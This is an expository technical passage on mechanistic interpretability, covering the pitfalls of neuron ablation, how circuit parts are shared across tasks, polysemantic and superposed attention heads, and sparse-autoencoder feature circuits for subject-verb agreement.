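| Neurons ablated | Outputs 1 and 2 when x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0 | Outputs 1 and 2 when x₁ = 0, x₂ = −0.8 |
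|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Shared neuron | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Inhibiting neuron | 0.8 and 3.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Both | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Ablating the shared neuron destroys half of two computations, the positive side of one and the negative side of the other. The inhibiting neuron is more misleading. It removes interference from the shared neuron, but we could mistake it for a neuron that represents $x_1$, because it responds only to $x_1$, or for one the network needs to compute $|x_2|$, because ablating it damages only output 2. When we ablate both neurons, output 2 is correct again for $x_1 = 0.8$, so the inhibiting neuron's apparent importance depends on whether the shared neuron is also ablated.

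A more recent network spreads each computation over more neurons. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with about two inputs nonzero at a time. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the same kind of readout as $r_A$ in the worked example.

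To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the input, the researchers applied the activations from one input to another input's set of neurons. For every pair of sets with the same size, the largest output was then the second input's. Ablating a single neuron in this network should weaken 10 to 12 outputs by very roughly a fifth each, because each output draws on only five to seven neurons. Someone searching for the neuron that computes a particular output would find several weak candidates, all of which also contribute to other outputs.

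This kind of sharing depends on the training objective. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the same network to minimise squared error, it computed 50 outputs well and the other 50 not at all. Sharing appeared only under losses that penalise large errors more heavily, such as the fourth power of the error. Language models have many layers and train on a different loss, so we can't infer from either toy network how common shared computation is in language models.

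In theory, many computations can share the same neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of its input features, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Shi and colleagues explain that each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are true. To read the result for one pair, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both inputs. When each average includes many neurons, ablating any one of them would barely change any answer, even though the answers depend entirely on the neurons as a group.

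### Which conclusions fail

Harm to a task after a neuron is ablated doesn't prove that the neuron supplies something the task needs, though people usually infer this. In the worked example, neuron 3 carries no information about $A$, yet ablating it changes the reading of $A$. An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the neuron supplies nothing, either. The replacement value may happen to match the original, as with mean ablation of neuron 2, or other neurons may carry the same information.

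Conclusions about where information is located have a similar weakness, because weights other than $r_A$ can also read $A$ exactly. Neuron 1 carries $A$ and nothing else, so a layer could read $A$ with the weights $(\sqrt2, 0, 0)$, and ablating neuron 2 would then not change the reading. The weights $r_A$ are the smallest that work, which makes them less sensitive to noise in the neurons, but the activations are identical with either set of weights. Ablation can show which neurons a later layer relies on, but the information may also be available elsewhere.

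*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied the methods of neuroscience to a processor that runs video games. The researchers removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none, and removing certain others stopped only one game. By the usual logic for calling something "the neuron for $X$", there would be a "Donkey Kong transistor". The researchers call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that one game happens to need and another does not.

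The mistake comes from naming a part after the behaviour that fails when the part is switched off. The transistors in that study had no unrelated jobs, so this can happen even when parts aren't polysemantic. Researchers could misname a neuron with one clear function in the same way, and the risk grows when an experiment includes only a few tasks.

### Which controls help

In the worked example, the simplest control is to vary $B$ while measuring $A$. If the effect of an ablation changes with $B$, it isn't an effect on $A$ alone. It also helps to replace neuron 2's activation with the value it would have on an input with the same $B$ but with $A = 0$. The reading of $A$ then drops from 3 to 2 whether or not $B$ is present, so the drop isolates neuron 2's contribution to that reading. The reading of $B$ still drops by 1, so the replacement also disrupts the other feature.

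Real experiments can rarely set features independently, but they can measure how an ablation affects tasks other than the target and compare this with the effect of ablating a similar group of neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) did both for words with two meanings, such as "match" and "light". The researchers ablated neurons that respond differently to a word's two senses and, for comparison, an equal number of "sense-blind" neurons that don't. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

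How much an ablation aimed at one sense of a word affects the other sense depends on which neurons the researcher picks. Across 53 words in GPT-2, mean ablation of the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the sense-blind neurons lowered perplexity by 0.07 on the first set of sentences and raised it by 0.17 on the second. For the single word "match", in one layer, ablating the sense-blind neurons damaged both senses about equally. A researcher who wanted to remove only one sense could not have used those neurons, but the model also had neurons that separated the two senses fairly well.

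Another idea is to ablate a unit only when its activation falls within the range typical of the unwanted concept. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried this on text classification in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. When they zeroed the 30% of units in Llama-3.2-3B that were most active for one news topic, accuracy fell by 93 percentage points on that topic and by 66 on the others. When they zeroed the same units only within the topic's typical range, accuracy on that topic fell just as much, but accuracy on the others fell by 48 points. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with full zeroing, but only to 8.0 with the restriction.

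The units that Haider and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, so this tells us little about MLP neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so we should expect its coordinates to mix concepts. Zeroing 30% of them is also a drastic intervention. The method works only if the concepts produce different activation levels in a unit. In the worked example, neuron 2 has the same activation when $A = 3$ and $B = 0$ as when $A = 0$ and $B = 3$, so no activation range could separate the two features.

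### Do circuits for different tasks share their parts?

The most systematic test of collateral damage ablates each task's circuit and measures every other task. Li and Subramani did this with five models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
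- indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must name the recipient in a sentence about two people, one of whom gives something to the other
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- answering the Easy questions of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions
- answering ARC's Challenge questions.

They kept the top 10% of nodes by attribution score for each example, and built a task's circuit from the nodes that recurred in at least half of the examples. They then zero-ablated that circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of each task. They did this with two kinds of node, single MLP neurons and larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). To compute attribution scores, they used both EAP-IG, which relies on integrated gradients, and RelP, which changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model's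 nonlinear parts.

In the table, recurrence, their measure of consistency, is the median share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the task circuit is ablated than when a random set of other nodes, matched in number and type, is ablated. It is given as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is.

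| Nodes and attribution method | Recurrence | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

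Circuits of heads and MLP blocks contain much the same parts from one example to the next, and when EAP-IG is used to find them, ablating them does far more damage than ablating random parts. They would pass as explanations by the usual standard, even though ablating the circuit for addition harms addition hardly more than ablating the circuit for a different task does. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recur across examples.

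Part of the contrast comes from the size of the nodes. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% of these 234 nodes has about 24 nodes, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The circuit for any task therefore includes nearly all the model's MLP blocks, and ablating it shuts down most of the roughly 240,000 neurons. The average neuron circuit in the same model has only 2,242 neurons, about 1% of the total, so ablating it should be more specific.

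Circuit size explains only part of the specificity gap. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gap shrank but remained at 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. They also ablated the heads and MLP blocks that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. In most tasks, this harmed other tasks at least as much as the task the components came from. The exception was addition, where ablating these components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

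The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that few neurons are important to two of these tasks. The number of nodes two neuron circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either, was at most 0.19 in any model, except for the two closely related ARC tasks, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Yet in Gemma 2 2B, addition, the colour questions and both ARC tasks lost between 26 and 31% of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was ablated. These circuits share few neurons, so much of the damage must have another cause. The ablated neurons may matter to another task on only a minority of its examples, or zeroing thousands of them may disturb later layers in general.

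A recurrence of 4% is low but well above chance. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. The interpretation of the low figure depends on why the neurons change between examples. Some of the variation may be noise in the attribution scores. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP found circuits of heads and MLP blocks that overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

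Some of the variation probably reflects the computation itself. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy perfect, but ablating the top 10% of features for each example reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. For a task like this, a circuit that includes only recurring parts omits the parts that determine the answer.

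The features otherwise gave much the same result as the neurons. Their specificity gap in Gemma 2 2B was 28.3% of the intact accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Recurrence averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where it was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not improve recurrence on the three tasks tested. So learned features did not remove the trade-off, although this is one model and the comparison is imperfect. The features came from the residual stream instead of the MLP layers, and the ablations did not affect whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, which was up to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer.

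### When sharing is real

Li and Subramani also suggest that a low specificity gap counts against a circuit only if the model ought to have a separate circuit for each task. Training may instead produce general-purpose parts that many tasks use, such as operations for retrieving information from the context, and these could help a model handle new tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. Two of the heads attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task, but the role of the MLP blocks is still unknown.

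The neuron results don't show which of these readings is right. If the 14 MLP blocks did the same job in every task, we might expect the same neurons inside them to be important each time, but the neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap. However, a task's neuron circuit covers only about 4% of the neuron circuit for a typical example, so neurons that serve several tasks on different examples could easily fall below the threshold.

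Ablation alone can't distinguish a general-purpose neuron from a polysemantic one, because several tasks get worse in both cases, but editing a direction could. In the worked example, neuron 2 serves two features, and subtracting $A$ times $a$ removes one without changing the other. If neuron 2 instead carried a single quantity that both tasks used, no edit to its activation could remove that quantity for one task and keep it for the other. A successful selective edit would therefore be good evidence that the neuron combines separate features. A failed edit would be weaker evidence that the neuron is general-purpose, since the researcher may have used the wrong directions.

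## Do attention heads have the same problem?

Li and Subramani's results are weak evidence about heads because their coarser circuits consisted mostly of MLP blocks. Other experiments show that heads, like neurons, often do several jobs, though partly for a different reason.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at the same position or an earlier one. A head multiplies $x_i$ by a weight matrix to get a query and $x_j$ by another to get a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax turns the scores for all positions into the attention weights $A_{ij}$. Two further matrices determine what the head copies. Leaving out a scaling factor,

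$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

In GPT-2 small, each head's query, key and value vectors have 64 numbers each, so an attention score can add up several different comparisons, and the head can write in up to 64 independent directions. However, the head applies the same weight to everything it copies from a given position.

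A head's 64 coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating its queries and keys in the same way leaves every attention score unchanged, and the output matrix can undo any rotation of the values. (Many current models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, which restricts the query and key rotations that leave the scores unchanged.) So there is no reason to inspect a head's coordinates one at a time, as one might inspect neurons. The boundaries between heads are not arbitrary, because each head has its own softmax.

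This makes a head with several jobs less puzzling than a neuron with several jobs. A neuron always writes the same vector, so a later layer needs other neurons to tell that neuron's meanings apart. A head can write in a different direction for each job, so a later layer can tell the jobs apart from that head's output alone. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HeadVis* that a head can be polysemantic without any superposition. Ablating the whole head would still disrupt every job, but removing one direction from its output might disrupt only one job.

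### The indirect-object circuit

The classic explanation in terms of heads concerns GPT-2 small, which has 144 of them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Five of these carry out the main steps:

1. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went".
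2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to "went". Both signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal.
4. Name mover heads, also at "to", look for names to copy. The signal steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

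The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when the name movers are missing. The full model favors the correct name by an average of 3.56 logits, and the circuit keeps 87% of that advantage when all other heads are mean-ablated.

The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is ablated. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLP blocks running throughout. The backup heads were also a surprise. Ablating all the name movers at once reduced the advantage by only 5%, so an ablation that left the backups in place would make the name movers look almost useless. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model made the two behave differently. The worst sets produced a gap of 3.09 logits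 and usually included heads from several classes.

The labels can also hide what information a head passes on. Wang and colleagues knew that the S-inhibition heads pass on something about the position of the first "John", but not what. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found three features in the output of layer 5 suggesting that the signal is whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

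They then tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of the two layers containing the induction heads with outputs from altered sentences. Changing all the names and adding filler text, but keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the effect, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

The label "induction head" is also loose. An induction head typically finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. In the indirect-object circuit, its output serves as a position signal instead. Kissane and colleagues also found that, of two induction heads in layer 5, head 5.1 requires a match of at least two words, while head 5.5 requires only one. When they shortened longer matches to a single word, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted word fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

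### When two tasks use the same heads

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. In that task, the model is given a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

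Such an overlap could mean that both tasks use the same algorithm, or only that they share parts, which might do different things in each. Some of the evidence favours a shared algorithm. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and their output influences which word the mover heads copy from the prompt. The mover heads copy colours in one task and names in the other, so they seem to do the same general job in both.

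In the indirect-object task, however, inhibition heads steer the movers away from one of the names, while in the coloured-objects task, three "content gatherer" heads steer them toward the object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, roughly chance level for three colours.

The inhibition heads are active in the coloured-objects task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the indirect-object task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads responded as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads can work together on a different task, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model uses them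 this way for coloured objects.

Two tasks may also share heads only because their answers have the same form. Both of these tasks end by copying a word from the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in its own experiments, where two tasks share heads but both require a yes-or-no answer. The shared heads might process the evidence or only prepare the answer. A large overlap is not inevitable, however. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small has essentially no heads in common with the indirect-object circuit.

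### How many jobs does a head do?

Two tasks are a small sample of what a head does. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten autoencoder features that the head contributed to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. They checked one of these heads, 10.2, by ablation and found that it mattered more than any other head in its layer both for copying digits from earlier in the text and for completing web addresses.

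Luger and colleagues give a clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Earlier work had concluded that one of its heads measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. But the head also attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model reads as two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are distinct inside the head as well as in the text.

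Another head in the same model shows how a head's jobs can be overcounted. Researchers knew it for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also attends to the relevant material in dialogues and sentiment-labelling tasks. The features differ in each case, but the head always seems to match "content marked as relevant" with "about to produce that content", and then copies that content. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one broad job, though they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test. Judging heads by whether their top features look related, as in the 90% estimate, could therefore lead researchers to misclassify a head like this as polysemantic.

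### One job spread over several heads

Conversely, a single attention function may be spread over several heads. In attention-head superposition, a layer implements more of these functions than it has heads, so each function uses several heads and each head contributes to several functions.

Researchers at Anthropic first looked for this in small artificial models, which they trained on rules such as "after 0, then later 1, predict 4" and "after 0, then later 2, predict 5" (*Circuits Updates — May 2023*). One head can't implement both rules by attending back to the 0, because it would copy the same thing from the 0 each time. Models with more rules than heads spread each rule over at least two heads.

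Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads are enough for a large number of these rules. The first head attends to the current token and predicts as though a 0 had appeared, so 1 always leads to 4. The second attends to the 0 if there is one and does nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. Neither head can be understood alone, and ablating the second would make the model predict 4 after every 1. But the researchers were no longer sure that dividing the task between heads in this way counted as superposition.

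A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), compressed five attention functions into two heads and arranged them in a regular geometric pattern, much as toy models arrange features in neurons. But the model was given the five attention patterns and only had to learn how to mix them.

Evidence from real language models is statistical. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders to imitate the attention layers of an 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature moves between positions according to its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features more often linked unrelated tokens. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition. They also found signs of sharing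 across layers, because one sparse autoencoder trained on two layers' value vectors needed about half as many active features as two separate ones.

He, Wang and colleagues trained a different replacement for attention layers, called Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), and traced its units back to the heads of Pythia-160M. About half the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more, although the paper's main text gives the share spanning several heads as only about 25%.

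A unit that draws on several heads need not involve superposition, because the heads may all do the same thing. One Lorsa unit predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two heads, each of which does induction on its own. The saving from an autoencoder that covers two layers could likewise arise because both layers move the same information. A convincing case of superposition would be a function that can be understood only by looking at several heads together. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

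### Units smaller than a head

Researchers have split the outputs of attention heads into finer units in several ways. Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the concatenated vectors from all the heads in a layer, so that one feature could span several heads. In GPT-2 small, they judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable. These features describe the information that heads bring to a position, but don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

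Lorsa replaces each attention layer with a much wider one, in which every head writes in only one direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time. Given "36 + 62 =", three of the new heads pick out the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads pick out 62 in a similar way. In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to describe as autoencoder features. They did better in six comparisons, worse in three and not significantly differently in 15. But most of the new heads were never active.

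Units that write in one direction also have a drawback, because they may split one behaviour among several units. Lorsa has separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian, among others. Luger and colleagues think behaviours like induction may be better understood as single units that write in many directions. If so, the original head could be closer to the right unit than the smaller heads it is split into.

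Nobody has split the computation of where a head attends as finely. He et al. found that Lorsa worked much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so groups of Lorsa heads share full-sized queries and keys. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single query and key directions, but could not match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active pairs. They suspect the approach itself is at fault.

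### Why a head attends where it does

It is possible to explain a score without splitting the head. If the residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. Write $f_a$ and $w_a$ for the values and directions of the features at the current position, and $g_b$ and $u_b$ for those at the earlier one. Then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, (W_Q w_a) \cdot (W_K u_b) + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}.$$

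*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced attention to individual autoencoder features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this idea in a method for tracing circuits, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and also computed how much each head contributes to one feature's influence on another. In their earlier circuits, they had treated attention patterns as given, which left out the crucial step on many prompts.

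One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features draw attention to "Sue": "Mary" with "word after Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. Suppose the first pair adds 3 to the attention score, the second adds 2, and the two cross-pairs add 0.1 each, so the score is 5.2. Removing the aunt feature from "Sue" would remove the second pair and one cross-pair, lowering the score to 3.1.

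Kamath and colleagues made an edit of this kind on a simpler prompt about an Aunt Sally. They removed the aunt features from "Sally" only where certain heads compute their attention scores, and the model then predicted typical aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to edit 3 to 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this is because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed cut the number of heads they had to edit by more than half.

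The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism for answering whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance" heads attend from the colour in the question to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance" heads do so when they don't. The model does not seem to work out the banana's colour first and compare it with the one in the question. Swapping a yellow feature for a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so they may do one general job across different tasks.

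A list of feature pairs explains the attention score between two positions, but not how positions then compete for attention. A head that scores A higher than B can attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise, and an analysis of one pair of positions would miss this rule. Individual examples can also suggest too broad a rule. The feature pairs for the line-width head seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

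Even a well-supported rule may cover only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links places that don't belong together. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. In one ordinary text, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had placed features related to Zambia because the text was about a trip there. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", so that the places matched, the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. But many other examples of the head's attention don't clearly fit the rule.

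Another option is to retrain the model to use fewer heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training made the model's attention sparse. Explaining 90% of one learned feature's influence on another then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", this meant five heads instead of more than forty. The simpler circuits belong to the retrained model, though, and the original may do the same task differently.

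## How do feature directions become the parts of a circuit?

Removing one function of a neuron or attention head without disturbing its others requires a feature direction, and researchers have to find these directions in the trained model. Marks and colleagues developed a procedure that finds candidate directions automatically and makes them the nodes of a circuit. They train sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, rewrite each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, score each feature by its estimated effect on the output, and then score the connections between the features they keep. Later methods follow the same outline but use transcoders, which make the connections easier to compute.

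### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy its input. The input $x$ is the vector of activations at one place in the model, and each hidden unit of the autoencoder is a feature. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$ of length one, which is its feature direction. With constants $b$ and $c_i$ that training also sets, the feature activations $f_i$ and the copy $\hat{x}$ are

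$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Copying alone would not lead to meaningful directions. With two features for each coordinate of $x$, one for positive values and one for negative values, the autoencoder could copy every input perfectly and reveal nothing new. Training therefore minimises the copying error plus a penalty on activity:

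$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

To copy the vector (3, 4) with features along the axes, the autoencoder needs activations of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can copy it with an activation of 5. If such vectors are common, the penalty on this sum favours giving them their own feature. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, but a count has no useful gradient, so they penalise the sum of the activations instead. Penalising the sum makes the activations slightly too low. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best activation for (3, 4) is 4.9 rather than 5.

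Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer, using eight billion activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. Some features stopped activating on any input during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to fit inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

A circuit needs features at many places in a model. Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, with one for the token embeddings and three for each layer, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, 64 times the width of the residual stream. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features were active on each token, depending on the layer, and they accounted for 85 to 96% of the variance. For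 Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used Gemma Scope, a published collection of autoencoders, with 16,384 features per autoencoder.

### Features plus an error

Whatever the autoencoder fails to copy is the error $\varepsilon$, so that

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon .$$

This equation holds exactly, however poor the autoencoder is, because the error is defined as the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. Replacing the activation with the features and the error therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but discarding the error changes it. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction in a single layer, the model's loss rose by between 0.24 and 0.58.

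Each error therefore gets its own node in the circuit. An error node has no interpretation, but it marks where the dictionary is missing something that matters to the output.

The error also complicates gradient calculations. Since $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, raising a feature's activation raises $\hat{x}$ and lowers $\varepsilon$ by the same amount. Their sum stays the same, so every feature appears to have no effect on the output. Treating the error as a constant when computing the features' gradients fixes this.

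### Scoring features and connections

The attribution estimate for a neuron, its change in activation times the gradient, works for features too. Let $g$ be the gradient of the quantity of interest $m$ with respect to $x$, and let primes mark values on the altered sentence, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher". Then

$$\text{score}_i = (f_i' - f_i)\,(d_i \cdot g), \qquad \text{score}_\varepsilon = (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon) \cdot g .$$

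For example, suppose the gradient is (1, 0.5). A plural feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) goes from 0 to 2 when the subject changes. Its direction has a dot product of 1 with the gradient, so its score is 2. A singular feature with the direction (0.8, −0.6) goes from 1 to 0 and scores −0.5. If the error changes by (0.2, 0.2), it scores 0.3. The three scores add up to 1.8, the same as the estimate for swapping the whole activation vector.

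Marks and colleagues compared such estimates with actual interventions. The estimates were generally good, but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients corrected much of this error, so they used it in their experiments. They averaged each node's score over a set of sentences and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value. When no natural altered sentence existed, they set $f_i'$ to zero, which estimates the effect of zero ablation.

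An edge from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ gets a similar score:

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = (f_s' - f_s) \times \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial f_s}\bigg|_{\text{direct}} \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_t}.$$

"Direct" means that the other nodes between the source and the target stay constant, so the score excludes influence that passes through them. If the source rises by 2, each unit of that rise directly adds 0.4 to the target, and each unit added to the target adds 1.5 to $m$, then the edge scores 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. A second threshold removes weak edges.

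### Subject-verb agreement in features

Marks and colleagues tested the procedure on four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents are"). The others place the subject and verb inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), or separate them with a relative clause or a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have"). They measured the model's preference for one verb form over the other. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on what they call neurons.

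| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error nodes that recover most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
| "Neurons" that recover half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

These faithfulness figures cover only the last two thirds of each circuit. The researchers left the first third of the model intact because early layers process particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuits.

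Counting nodes favors feature circuits, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance fell sharply and no number of features could restore it. Removing only the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

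Ablating the circuit gives a fairer comparison, because the errors can stay in place. Ablating only a few features eliminated the models' ability to choose the right verb. To get the same result with "neurons", hundreds had to be ablated in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B.

Those "neurons" are mostly arbitrary coordinates rather than hidden units of the MLPs, so we would expect them to make poor circuit units. Arora and colleagues have since tried hidden units on the same benchmark.

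The features were also easier to understand. Machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety scored units of Pythia-70M from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and features from an agreement circuit averaged 62.3. The corresponding averages for "neurons" were 32.6 and 30.2.

To see how the models do the task, Marks and colleagues examined smaller circuits for sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has". In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the main verb. Gemma 2 2B also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but not on a singular noun inside it.

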